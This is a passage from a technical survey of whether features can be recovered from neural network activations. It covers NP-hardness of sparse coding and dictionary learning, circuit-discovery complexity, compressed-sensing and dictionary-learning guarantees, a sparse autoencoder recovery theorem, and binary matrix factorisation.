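rounded up, where ε is the tolerance, Opt(ε/2) is the smallest number of features that achieves half that error, and W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W after scaling its columns to length one. If ‖W⁺‖ is 1, the tolerance is 1% of the length of x, and ten features would achieve half that error, the guarantee allows 829 features. No fast algorithm can promise a small constant factor on every instance. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, showed that it is NP-hard to come within a factor of (1 − α) ln m of the sparsest code, for any α between 0 and 1. For m = 4,096 the logarithm is 8.3, although the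 theorem describes how the factor grows with m and doesn't fix it for any particular layer.

A network's activation, unlike an arbitrary vector, presumably has a sparse code, but that alone doesn't remove the hardness. *Sparse Solutions to Nonnegative Linear Systems and Applications* (2015) shows that even when some non-negative code with k active features is guaranteed to reproduce x exactly, it is NP-hard to find a code with relative error below ε whose number of active features grows more slowly than k ln(1/ε).

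Interpretability researchers have used this kind of theorem to justify their choice of method. A post by the Stanford AI Lab quotes Bricken and colleagues, who gave two reasons in 2023 for training SAEs instead of using older dictionary-learning algorithms. The first was scale, and the second was a worry that the older algorithms might be too strong and recover features that the network itself can't access. They reasoned that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard and that the network is certainly not doing it.

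### When the dictionary is unknown

Being free to choose the dictionary might seem to make the task easier, because one could pick directions that suit the data. If d is at least n, it does: one can make every activation its own feature direction, and every code then has a single active feature. Tillmann studied what happens with fewer features than activations. Write X for the matrix whose columns are the n activations and Z for the matrix of their codes. The task is to

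minimise ‖Z‖₀ over W and Z, subject to WZ = X

where ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries in all the codes together. Suppose the activations are (1,1), (2,2) and (1,0). With directions along the axes, the codes have five nonzero entries. With the directions (1,1) and (1,0), they have three.

Tillmann proved that this problem is NP-hard even when there are exactly as many features as dimensions (d = m). W is then an invertible square matrix and Z = W⁻¹X, so the problem is to find the invertible matrix that produces as many zeros as possible when it multiplies X. McCormick's 1983 dissertation had already shown this to be NP-hard. The problem remains hard even if every entry of X is 0 or 1, so dynamic programming can't exploit small numbers as it does for subset sum. Superposition plays no part in this result, because all the difficulty lies in finding W when d = m.

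Approximation is also hard. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of 2 to the power (log m)^(1−ε) of the smallest possible, for any ε above zero. This factor grows faster than any power of log m but more slowly than any power of m. Tillmann concluded that the results justify the common practice of using heuristics without performance guarantees.

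The theorem requires exact reconstruction and counts nonzero entries, so it does not cover the loss of a standard SAE. Tillmann listed the variants with noise and with the ‖z‖₁ penalty as open problems.

*Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo, 2015) allows reconstruction errors. It proves that minimising the squared error with a limit on the number of active features per activation is NP-hard, even with two features and only one active at a time. If the dictionary is known, trying every allowed combination of features is fast for any fixed limit, so the hardness comes from not knowing the dictionary.

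The proof starts from the densest cut problem: divide the vertices of a graph into two groups P and Q so that the number of edges between them, divided by |P| × |Q|, is as large as possible. Each vertex becomes an activation and each edge a coordinate. In that coordinate, one endpoint of the edge has the value 1, the other has −1, and every other vertex has 0. Suppose for now that codes are on/off, with one feature on for each activation. The features then split the vertices into two groups, and the best direction for each group is the average of its activations. If both ends of an edge are in the same group, they cancel in the average, and the edge contributes 2 to the squared error. If they are in different groups, the edge contributes only 2 − 1/|P| − 1/|Q|. Adding up over all edges gives

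error = 2 × (number of edges) − (number of vertices) × (edges between P and Q) / (|P| × |Q|)

so the lowest error corresponds to the densest cut. In a square with four vertices and four edges, pairing opposite corners puts all four edges between the groups and gives an error of 8 − 4 = 4. Pairing neighbours puts only two edges between them and gives 8 − 2 = 6.

Real-valued strengths would break this correspondence, so the proof adds a coordinate in which all n activations have the value 6n⁷. Reconstructing such a large number forces every active strength to be almost exactly 1. For 100 activations, the extra coordinate is 6 × 10¹⁴, while all the others are −1, 0 or 1. The proof then requires a total squared error within about 0.00001 of the minimum, on data whose total squared length is about 4 × 10³¹. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so rounding would erase all the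 information about the graph. If the features are already on/off, the extra coordinate is unnecessary, and there are hard instances that contain only small numbers.

Factoring a matrix of activations into a dictionary and binary codes is usually called binary matrix factorisation. It is NP-hard even with a single on/off feature and a constant offset, because minimising the squared error is then the two-centre k-means problem that Tosh and Dasgupta started from. Changing the measure of error doesn't make factorisation easy in general. *A PTAS for ℓ₀-Low Rank Approximation* (2023) studies how to find a matrix of a given rank that differs from the data in as few entries as possible, without requiring binary factors. Getting within a factor proportional to log n of the best answer is NP-hard if the rank can grow with the input. For a fixed rank, the paper gives a polynomial-time scheme that comes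 as close to the best answer as one likes.

Training an SAE means training a small ReLU network, and finding the lowest squared error for a ReLU network is NP-hard in the worst case, even with a single unit. But the usual proofs rely on choosing the inputs and target outputs separately, whereas an SAE's target output is its input. The theorems on dictionary learning don't transfer automatically either, because they allow any codes, and an SAE can use only those its one-layer encoder can compute. So neither set of results directly proves that minimising the SAE loss is hard, though it would be surprising if it were easy in general.

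### Circuit discovery

Feature extraction is one of several interpretability tasks with hardness results. Another is circuit discovery, the search for the neurons responsible for some behaviour of a network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed it for multi-layer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers and also a component of transformers. They defined a circuit as a subset of the neurons and called each kind of search a "query". The table gives their results for circuits that only have to work on given inputs.

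| Query | What it looks for | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | at most u neurons that reproduce the output without the rest | NP-complete |
| Ablation | at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Clamping | at most u neurons that change the output when held at a set value | NP-complete |
| Patching | at most u neurons that produce another input's output when they take their activations from that input | NP-complete |
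| Necessary circuit | at most u neurons that include part of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
| Robustness | whether the output survives the removal of any u neurons from a given set | coNP-complete |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it can't do without | polynomial time |
| Gnostic neurons | at least u neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | polynomial time |

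NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems that belong to NP, and coNP-complete problems are the same problems with the "yes" and "no" answers exchanged. Finding a sufficient circuit that must match the network on every possible input is harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit means comparing outputs on all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximation for most of the hard queries, including algorithms that are right with high probability.

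They then asked whether the hardness comes from some quantity that is small in practice. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if an algorithm can solve it in time that is exponential only in such a quantity. The sufficient-circuit problem remains intractable in this sense even when the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, the size of its weights and the size of the circuit are all small. For robustness, limiting the number of neurons being tested does help. To test 20 neurons on one input, an algorithm has to try about a million combinations, whatever the size of the network.

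Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is hard, but it is easy to find a quasi-minimal one, meaning a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without. An algorithm can remove neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes. Restoring the last neuron removed gives a quasi-minimal circuit, though its other neurons may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues note that a popular automated method, which prunes a network component by component, suits this easier problem but can't be expected to solve the harder one.

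They conclude that the results should not discourage efforts to interpret networks, and recommend looking for helpful parameters, more modest queries and structure in real networks. On the evidence so far, they doubt that trained networks are structured in a way that makes circuits easy to find, because existing heuristics often return circuits that are unfaithful, far from minimal or inconsistent across tasks. But weak heuristics could fail in these ways even on easy instances, so the failures are little evidence that real instances are hard.

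A circuit query starts with a list of units, the neurons, and a behaviour to explain, and the difficulty is choosing a subset of those units. Feature recovery starts with only the activations, so the units themselves have to be found. A circuit query could therefore still be hard for someone with a perfect dictionary, and being able to solve circuit queries instantly would not reveal any feature directions.

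The gnostic-neuron query comes closest to feature recovery. It assumes that someone has already sorted the inputs by the feature in question, for instance into French and English texts, so it is easy to answer by running the network on both sets and checking each neuron. Labels also make the search easy when a feature is spread over many neurons. Linear programming can quickly find a direction v such that v · x exceeds a threshold on every French text and stays below it on every English one, if such a direction exists. This v need not equal the column of W for French. Neither search faces the hardness of dictionary learning, where there are no labels and the codes are unknown.

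### What a hard instance requires of a network

In the exact-cover construction, the number of active features is a third of the number of dimensions, so a layer with 3,072 dimensions would have 1,024 features active on a single input. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if they share one item and 2/3 if they share two, whereas random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value.

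Hardness doesn't require a large fraction of the features to be active. Adding thousands of coordinates that are always zero to an instance with 90 items and 30 active features makes k a small fraction of m. But this doesn't reduce the overlaps, and the recovery guarantees from compressed sensing require low overlap relative to the number of active features. The argument for a limit therefore requires the features of a trained network to overlap heavily, in large groups, with many of them active at once.

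Even that would not be enough for the NP-hardness theorems to apply. There would also have to be a fast procedure that turns every exact-cover problem into a network and an input whose activation encodes the problem. This is simple if the weights can be set by hand, because a linear layer with one column per triple and on/off inputs is enough. None of these proofs gives such a procedure for networks that gradient descent produces from natural data, and there is no obvious reason why a network trained to predict text would encode arbitrary covering problems.

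The inference theorems also treat W as part of the input, so NP-hardness rules out a fast method that works for every dictionary, but not one tailored to a particular W. A researcher studies one network at a time, and it may be worth doing a great deal of computation on its dictionary once and then reusing the result for billions of activations.

A weaker claim of a limit may still hold for related features, such as dog breeds. These may well have similar directions and be active together, and no recovery guarantee would then cover them. How much this matters depends on the size of the group. If 30 such features overlap with each other but hardly with the rest, a computer can try all of the group's roughly one billion on/off combinations. With 300 features, it can't try them all, and recovering them would depend on further structure in their directions or in how often they occur together.

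## The argument that realistic assumptions make recovery tractable

The instances that make inference and dictionary learning NP-hard have heavily overlapping features or no true dictionary. Researchers who expect feature extraction to succeed reply that real activations need not have these properties. When codes are sparse and feature directions are well spread, polynomial-time algorithms provably recover the codes, and under further assumptions they also recover the dictionary.

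Klindt and colleagues give an explicit version of this reply, starting from a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues. The theorem covers a continuous encoder followed by a linear classifier that reaches the lowest possible classification loss on images generated from hidden variables. Under its assumptions about how the images are generated, the encoder's activation x is a linear function of the hidden variables z, even if the images depend on them nonlinearly. This would justify the equation x = Wz. Since only a few variables are active in any one image, Klindt and colleagues then appeal to compressed sensing to recover z from x. Nobody knows the true variables behind a real network, so they propose checking the result by how interpretable it is to people, on the assumption that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture of features.

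Proponents cite some encouraging evidence from word embeddings. In one test, people tried to spot the intruder in a list of otherwise related words. They succeeded 57% of the time with lists made from the raw embeddings and 71% with lists made from sparse codes. In another study, precision on an interpretability task rose from 46% to 92%. Sparse codes therefore seem easier to understand, though a direction can be easy to understand even if the network doesn't use it.

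Klindt and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument between the linearity theorem and compressed sensing. The theorem assumes exactly as many hidden variables as dimensions, so it excludes superposition, which is the case that needs compressed sensing. It also places the hidden variables on a sphere, where typically all of them are nonzero, while compressed sensing requires most of them to be zero. And a linear map isn't enough for sparse recovery, because W also has to keep different sparse codes distinguishable.

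### Reading codes through a known dictionary

Suppose that W is known, its columns have length one, and there is no noise. *Basis pursuit* chooses, among all codes that reproduce the activation, the one with the smallest total strength:

minimise ‖z‖₁ over all z with Wz = x

This is a linear program, which standard software solves in polynomial time. If the directions are (1,0), (0,1) and (0.71, 0.71) and the activation is (1,1), one possible code uses the first two directions at strength 1, for a total of 2. Another uses only the third direction, at strength 1.41, and basis pursuit chooses this one. (Klindt and colleagues call sparse inference NP-hard, but that applies to counting active features, not to the ‖z‖₁ penalty in the objective they write down.)

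The simplest guarantee uses the *coherence* of the dictionary, the largest overlap between any two feature directions:

μ = max |wᵢ · wⱼ| over all i ≠ j

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, proved that basis pursuit finds the true code whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

To prove this, let z be the true code and z + h another code for the same activation, so that Wh = 0. Taking the dot product of this equation with wⱼ shows that |hⱼ| is at most μ(‖h‖₁ − |hⱼ|), and therefore at most μ/(1 + μ) times ‖h‖₁. Under the condition on k, the entries of h where z is active then make up less than half of ‖h‖₁. Adding h to z can lower the total strength on the active entries by less than half of ‖h‖₁, and it raises the total strength on the inactive entries by more than half. So z + h always has a larger total strength than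 z.

However, the coherence condition can guarantee recovery only when few features are active. By the Welch bound, when d is much larger than m, some pair of directions must overlap by at least about 1/√m, so the condition allows at most about √m/2 active features. A layer with 1,536 dimensions and 66,000 features could have at most 20 active features, and only if the directions were arranged to make the largest overlap as small as possible. If the directions were random, the largest overlap among the roughly two billion pairs would be about 0.16, and the condition would allow only three.

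The trouble is that coherence depends only on the worst pair and assumes that all overlaps add up in the most damaging way. The *restricted isometry property* looks at whole groups of directions. A dictionary has this property at order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every z with at most s nonzero entries

where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In other words, W roughly preserves the length of every sparse code. If two different codes with k active features produced the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and W would send it to zero, so the property at order 2k with δ < 1 rules this out. The three directions 120 degrees apart in the example from Shi and colleagues fail at order 3, so spreading the directions as far apart as possible doesn't guarantee recovery.

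Cai and Zhang (2014), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals and Low-Rank Matrices*, proved that δ < 0.71 at order 2k is enough for basis pursuit to recover every code with k active features. With noise, a version that allows a small reconstruction error returns a code whose error is proportional to the noise. Random dictionaries have the property with high probability once

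m ≥ C k log(d/k)

for some constant C. The logarithm comes from counting. There are roughly exp(k log(d/k)) possible sets of k features, and the chance that a random dictionary distorts any given set too much falls exponentially with m, so m has to grow in proportion to k log(d/k) for every set to be safe at once.

For the layer with 1,536 dimensions and 66,000 features, setting C = 1 would allow about 280 active features, and C = 2 about 120, which is still far more than the 20 that coherence could guarantee. Klindt and colleagues also leave out the constant when they plot this limit for several well-known models, so their plot shows how the limit scales but not exactly where it lies. In the earlier example with 50 dimensions, 1,000 random directions and five active features, basis pursuit should usually find the active features in well under a second.

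So inference is easy for most randomly drawn dictionaries. But a trained network's dictionary is not drawn at random, and it is hard to check whether it behaves as if it were. Computing the constant δ of a given matrix is NP-hard, as Tillmann and Pfetsch (2014) proved in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property, and Related Concepts in Compressed Sensing*.

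### Learning an unknown dictionary

Klindt and colleagues note that it is unrealistic to assume W is known. But polynomial-time algorithms also exist for dictionary learning, where W must be learned, and they recover the ground truth from data generated by the model.

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, treated the case with as many features as dimensions. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the activations and Z the matrix of their codes, so X = WZ. Because W is invertible, each row of Z is a weighted sum of the rows of X, and it is unusually sparse because most features are off on most inputs. Their algorithm looks for sparse weighted sums of the rows of X by solving a series of linear programs, and each solution gives one feature's strengths on all the inputs. Tillmann showed that this problem is NP-hard for arbitrary activations, but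 linear programming solves it when the codes are random and have up to about √m active features.

With superposition, W has no inverse, so recovering the features requires a different approach. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, group the activations that share a feature. As a simplified example with on/off features, suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 features with random directions, five features are active on each input, and the sample contains a million activations.

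1. Compute the dot product of every pair of activations. If two inputs share no feature, the result is a sum of 25 small overlaps, each about 1/64 in size and of random sign, so it is typically within 0.08 of zero. If they share one feature, it is typically within 0.08 of one. Link every pair whose dot product exceeds ½.
2. A link shows that two inputs have a feature in common, but not which other inputs have it too. To find these, take a linked pair and a third input, and count the inputs linked to all three. If all three contain the same feature, then every input with that feature counts, which makes about 76. If they don't, an input has to share different features with them by coincidence, and the expected count is below one. The third inputs with high counts form the feature's group.
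3. Average the activations in the group and subtract the average of all activations. Features other than the shared one are as common inside the group as outside, so they cancel apart from sampling error. With 76 activations, the result has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the true direction, and more data improves it.

This takes about 500 billion dot products, but the number grows only with the square of the sample size, and no step searches over combinations of features.

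Each step works only under certain assumptions. The first step requires the accumulated overlaps, which are about k/√m, to stay well below 1. If 64 features were active in this layer, the overlaps would be as large as the signal. The second step requires coincidences to be rare, so features must be close to independent and k must be small compared with d^(2/5). Counting links to more than three inputs raises this exponent towards 1/2. The third step fails if another feature is usually active alongside the shared one, because the subtraction then doesn't remove that other feature's direction.

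Practitioners alternate between updating the codes and updating the dictionary, which also works if the initial dictionary is close enough to the true one. Agarwal and colleagues, in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, infer the codes by minimising ‖z‖₁ and then update the dictionary by least squares. They proved that this converges to the true dictionary if the initial error in each direction is at most of order 1/k². Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, allow a much larger initial error, of order 1/log m, and show how to find such a starting point efficiently. Their inference step also takes less computation. It computes the dot product of the activation with each estimated direction and sets the small results to zero, which is nearly what the encoder of an SAE does. A one-layer encoder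 is therefore good enough for learning the dictionary when codes are very sparse, even though it can't always find the best code.

All these guarantees stop near √m active features. Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014) got past this limit in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* by using higher moments. For a unit vector u, the average of a high power of u · x is largest when u is close to a single feature direction, because a few large values then contribute more than many moderate ones. Maximising such a polynomial is hard in general. The sum-of-squares method replaces it with a sequence of increasingly large convex problems, and a moderately large one is enough for these data. The algorithm is more a theoretical achievement than a practical one, because the convex problems become enormous for a layer with thousands of dimensions.

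| Algorithm | Dictionary | Codes | Active features allowed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) | invertible, d = m | independent entries | √m |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013) | low coherence, d may exceed m | nearly independent features | √m / log m, and less than √d |
| Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra (2015) | low coherence, d at most a constant times m | nearly independent features | √m / log m |
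| Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014) | d at most a constant times m, no limit on coherence | features seldom active together | d^(1−ε) in polynomial time, or a small fraction of d in time d^(O(log d)) |

The theorems in the table also assume that strengths are negative as often as positive, which isn't true of on/off features. The example above suggests that the assumption isn't essential, and some algorithms depend on codes being binary. The limits on d are more restrictive. Interpretability researchers often train dictionaries dozens of times larger than the layer, and the guarantees of a theorem that treats d/m as a constant may weaken quickly as this ratio grows.

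### Mixtures and local maxima

If exactly one feature is active at a time, the model is a mixture of Gaussians. Tosh and Dasgupta showed that fitting even a single on/off feature by maximum likelihood is NP-hard for arbitrary points. *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians* (Xu, Hsu and Maleki, 2016) studies the case where the points do come from such a model, the feature is on half the time, and the noise covariance is known.

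They analysed *expectation maximisation* (EM), the usual algorithm for fitting mixtures. EM starts with a guess for each centre, computes the probability that each point belongs to each centre, moves each centre to the average of the points weighted by these probabilities, and repeats. With unlimited data, it converges to the true centres unless the line between the two initial guesses is exactly perpendicular to the feature direction, in which case both guesses end up at the midpoint between the true centres. A random start avoids this with probability one. The result holds however close together the two clusters are. The theorem doesn't cover a feature that is on in 1% of inputs, which is closer to what interpretability researchers are looking for.

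*Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) shows that EM can fail badly with three or more clusters, even when the clusters are equally common, well separated and spherical, and the data are unlimited. Suppose the true centres lie on a line at 0, 20 and 1,000, with noise of standard deviation 1, and that one estimated centre is at 10 and the other two are at 1,000. The average log-likelihood is then about 33 per point worse than at the true centres. The two estimated centres at 1,000 are too far from the other clusters to be drawn towards them, so small movements of the centres barely improve the likelihood, and it has a local maximum nearby. Spacing the clusters further apart can make such a maximum arbitrarily bad.

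Random starts often lead to such places. If the starting centres are random data points, the chance of getting one from each cluster is 22% with three clusters and about 0.04% with ten. Jin and colleagues proved that for some well-separated mixtures, the probability that EM fails from such a start approaches one exponentially fast as the number of clusters grows, so restarting it many times would not help much.

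Other algorithms easily handle the data on which this one fails. Jin and colleagues mention a remedy by Dasgupta and Schulman that stays close to EM. It starts with too many centres, so that every cluster probably gets at least one, and removes the surplus later. The moment methods mentioned earlier avoid local search, and they need no minimum distance between clusters when the centres are linearly independent. However, Regev and Vijayaraghavan (2017) write in *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* that moment methods seem less robust to noise than clustering and iterative methods.

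Without linear independence, the distance between clusters matters. Regev and Vijayaraghavan found that the threshold for d equally common clusters is √log d, in units of the noise. If all centres are at least a constant times this far apart, a sample of polynomial size determines them. If the distance is of a smaller order, some mixtures require more than polynomially many samples, regardless of computing power. In 2017, the best efficient algorithm needed a distance of about min(d, m)^(1/4), and it was an open question whether a fast algorithm could work near the threshold. Liu and Li (2022) largely settled this in *Clustering Mixtures with Almost Optimal Separation in Polynomial Time*, with an algorithm that needs only slightly more than √log d.

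These results don't extend directly to several active features. With 1,000 features, the activations form a mixture with 8.25 trillion clusters, one for each possible set of five active features, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of clusters is too slow to be useful. Dictionary-learning algorithms are fast because they use the fact that all the cluster centres are sums of the same 1,000 directions.

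### A recovery theorem for sparse autoencoders

None of these theorems concerns an SAE trained by gradient descent. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) try to prove one that does, and they believe theirs is the first proof that an SAE training algorithm recovers all the true features.

Chen and colleagues assume that x = Wz without noise. The strengths are non-negative, each code has length one, and the number of active features stays bounded as d grows. When a feature is active, its average strength must not be negligible. Any two directions must be nearly perpendicular. Features must also seldom occur together. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the fraction that also contains any particular other feature must be much smaller than 1/√d. Under these conditions, they prove that the data nearly determine the dictionary. Any other dictionary that satisfies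 the conditions and fits the data equally well either consists of the same directions or splits some of them into several pieces that combine to give the original.

The training algorithm, *bias adaptation*, directly controls how often each hidden unit fires instead of using a sparsity penalty. A hidden unit's bias is the number added to its input before the ReLU, so a lower bias makes it fire less often. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve the reconstruction. Every 50 steps, the algorithm compares each unit's firing rate with a target, lowers the bias of units that fire too often, and raises the bias of units that rarely fire. The version for real networks, called Group Bias Adaptation, gives different groups of units different targets so that some groups can specialise in common features and others in rare ones. By default, the targets range from 10% of inputs down to 0.1%.

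The theorem covers a simpler version with random Gaussian feature directions, a smooth substitute for the ReLU, and a fixed bias that makes every unit fire on a fraction p of inputs. It scales down each unit's output so far that the units don't influence each other. All features must be about equally common, and p must be somewhat higher than their frequency. With high probability, every feature then has a unit whose weights point almost exactly in the feature's direction after a number of steps that doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

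The proof resembles the grouping algorithm of Arora, Ge and Moitra. If enough units start with random weights, each feature will have at least one unit that happens to be unusually well aligned with it. A negative bias keeps this unit silent on most inputs, but it fires far more often on inputs that contain the feature than on others. Each gradient step moves the unit's weights towards a weighted average of the inputs on which it fired. The feature is over-represented in that average, so the unit becomes better aligned with the feature and fires on more of the inputs that contain it. The large number of units plays the same role as the surplus centres in Dasgupta and Schulman's version of EM.

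The number of units that the theorem requires is very large, roughly

d × (1/p)^(1/h²)

where h is a strength that the feature reaches on a reasonable share of the inputs that contain it. If k features are always active at equal strength, h is 1/√k and the exponent is k. For 384 features, three active at a time and p = 0.01, this comes to 384 million units. Simulations with these settings used 1,024. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by the interaction between units that the theorem leaves out. Once one unit reconstructs a feature, the feature disappears from the remaining error, and other units have no reason to learn it again. With 50 equally strong features, the formula gives a number with more than 100 digits, so the theorem supports the idea that SAEs can find features but says little about codes as dense as those in language models. The exponent is much smaller for a dominant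 feature. If h is ½, it is only 4.

The simulations also tested the limit on co-occurrence. With 256 features in 48 dimensions, 1/√d is about 6%. The share of features recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached that level, so the limit seems to reflect how the algorithm behaves and isn't just an assumption that makes the proof easier.

Chen and colleagues then trained SAEs with about 66,000 units on 1,536-dimensional activations from three layers of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 100 million tokens of code or Wikipedia text. At the same sparsity, Group Bias Adaptation reconstructed the activations about as well as a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the most active units, and better than an SAE with the ‖z‖₁ penalty. It didn't need much tuning, and its performance changed little across a range of targets and numbers of groups.

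Since the true features are unknown, these measurements can't show that the method recovered them. As a proxy, Chen and colleagues trained each SAE three times from different random starts and checked how many units had a close match in every other run. Group Bias Adaptation was more consistent than TopK, but the ‖z‖₁ penalty was more consistent than Group Bias Adaptation in three of four comparisons. The comparisons covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of units, ranked by how strongly or how selectively they fired, and the one in which Group Bias Adaptation did better involved about 33 units. Consistency is only weak evidence of recovery, because a method can find the same wrong features in every run.

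### The assumptions on real activations

**Sparsity.** Counting the features active in a real activation requires the true codes, so researchers can only count the units that a fitted dictionary uses. In the Qwen experiments, the TopK SAEs used between 50 and 600 units per activation, and needed 300 to match the reconstruction of Group Bias Adaptation. The square root of 1,536 is about 39, so the guarantees based on coherence and those for the √m algorithms don't cover even 50 active features. Compressed sensing might cover 50 or 100 if the directions behave like random ones, but 300 is too many even with C = 1. However, an imperfect dictionary may need more units than there are active features, so the true codes could be sparser.

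**Linearity.** Klindt and colleagues' very small test on pairs of images supports the idea that features add up. But they also point out that the directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" have the same sum whether the triangle or the square is blue, so a network that distinguishes these pictures must represent more than the four features. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which language models represent days of the week and months as circles in two-dimensional planes. Changing the activation within these planes changed the models' answers, which is good evidence that the models use them. Researchers still dispute whether the circles are single two-dimensional features or several ordinary features that occur together.

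**Well-spread directions.** Chen and colleagues say that low coherence is difficult to verify on real data. One can measure the overlaps between an SAE's estimated directions, but the true directions may overlap differently. If one treats each token as a feature, however, the directions can be read directly from a language model's output matrix. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined the overlaps in that matrix and related their average size to the model's loss. But coherence depends on the largest overlap, and the average can be low even when many pairs of directions overlap heavily.

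The guarantee based on restricted isometry no longer applies if even one pair of features has directions that are too similar. If two breeds of dog have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8, δ is at least 0.8, above the limit of 0.71. The guarantee covers exact recovery of every sparse code, so a dictionary fails the test even if only the codes involving these two breeds are hard to recover. A theorem that guaranteed recovery of most features and allowed confusion within small groups of similar ones would be more useful for interpretability.

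**Independence** is probably the least realistic assumption. If a network has features for "dog" and "animal", every input that contains the first also contains the second, so their co-occurrence is 100%. Chen and colleagues' condition requires it to be much less than 1/√d, which is 0.4% for 65,536 features. The condition becomes stricter as the number of features grows. The grouping algorithm would fail here, not just lack a proof, because it would average all the inputs with dogs and return the sum of the two directions. Using that sum would also lower a sparsity penalty, since a dictionary with one direction for "animal" and another for "dog and animal" represents a dog with one active feature instead of two. More computing power would find this dictionary faster but would not recover the separate direction for "dog".

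## Algorithms that exploit binary features

The guarantees for sparse codes fail when features regularly occur together, as "dog" and "animal" do. If every feature is strictly on or off, an algorithm can use that fact instead of requiring that few features are active. The main algorithms of this kind work even when features are strongly correlated or have similar directions, but they need at least as many dimensions as features. They also assume on/off values, while networks may store graded strengths or probabilities.

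### Two-valued readings

Suppose there are two binary features, with directions (2,1) and (1,3), and no noise. The activations are then (0,0), (2,1), (1,3) and (3,4). Someone who sees only these four points can look for a nonzero vector v whose dot product with every activation is 0 or 1. The vector (3/5, −1/5) gives 0, 1, 0 and 1, which are the values of feature 1, and (−1/5, 2/5) gives 0, 0, 1 and 1, which are the values of feature 2. No other nonzero vector works. If the dot products with (2,1) and (1,3) are a and b, the dot product with (3,4) is a + b, so a and b cannot both be 1. Once these feature values (the codes) are known, solving linear equations gives the feature directions (the dictionary).

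This search works without sparse codes or well-spread directions. For example, two dog breeds whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 are too similar for the guarantee based on restricted isometry, but each still has a two-valued reading. If both directions have length one, the vector v that reads one breed and is orthogonal to the other's direction has length 1.67, so noise in the reading grows by that factor.

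The search works only if the right combinations of features occur in the data. If the two features in the example never occur together, (3,4) is missing, and v = (2/5, 1/5) gives the readings 0, 1 and 1, which show whether either feature is present. Three vectors now give readings of only 0 and 1, and any two of them give a dictionary that fits the data perfectly.

A different ambiguity arises when one feature implies another. Let feature 1 be "dog" and feature 2 "animal", so (2,1) never appears. Then v = (−4/5, 3/5) gives a reading of 1 on (1,3) and 0 on (3,4), so it detects "animal but not dog". Using this reading together with "dog" gives a dictionary with (1,3) for "animal but not dog" and (3,4) for "dog and animal", which has a lower sparsity penalty than the true dictionary. Both dictionaries satisfy the binary constraint, so the constraint doesn't cause the mistake, but it can't correct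 it.

Jaffe, Weiss and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Binary Latent Variable Models*, state the condition that rules out such ambiguities. Let Z be the matrix with d rows and n columns whose columns are the codes. They call Z *rigid* if, for every vector u other than zero,

uᵀZ contains only 0s and 1s exactly when u is one of the unit vectors e₁, …, e_d

where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. In other words, no combination of features is itself two-valued. If Z is rigid and the feature directions are linearly independent, the data determine both W and Z up to the numbering of the features, and the two-valued readings are exactly the d features.

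Rigidity holds, for example, if the sample contains each feature on its own and each pair with nothing else active. Those exact inputs aren't necessary, but every pair of features must occur together at least once, and every feature must occur at least once without each of the others. Mutually exclusive features, such as those for the identity of the current token, are therefore the worst case for rigidity, although the guarantees for dictionary learning require co-occurrence to be rare. With d such features, each of the 2ᵈ − 1 nonempty groups gives a two-valued reading.

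Recovering rare features takes a lot of data. If 1,000 features are each on independently in 0.5% of inputs, so that five are on at a time on average, it takes about 700,000 activations to have a 99% chance of seeing every pair of features on together at least once.

Jaffe and colleagues suggest that an always-on feature can model a constant offset, but such a feature breaks rigidity, because subtracting the reading of feature j from the constant reading 1 gives another two-valued reading, "feature j is off". Recovering the features then requires a further rule for which state counts as on, such as choosing the rarer one.

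### Trying every pattern

In *Matrix factorization with Binary Components*, Slawski, Hein and Lutsik (2014) found that it is enough to try a finite list of the infinitely many vectors v. For activations without noise, their algorithm works as follows.

1. Choose d activations that are linearly independent. Every other activation is a weighted sum of these.
2. Go through all 2ᵈ ways of assigning 0 or 1 to the chosen activations. Each assignment fixes the readings on all the other activations.
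3. Keep the assignments for which those other readings are also 0 or 1.
4. Use d linearly independent sets of readings from those that remain as the rows of Z, and solve X = WZ for the dictionary, where X is the matrix whose columns are the activations.

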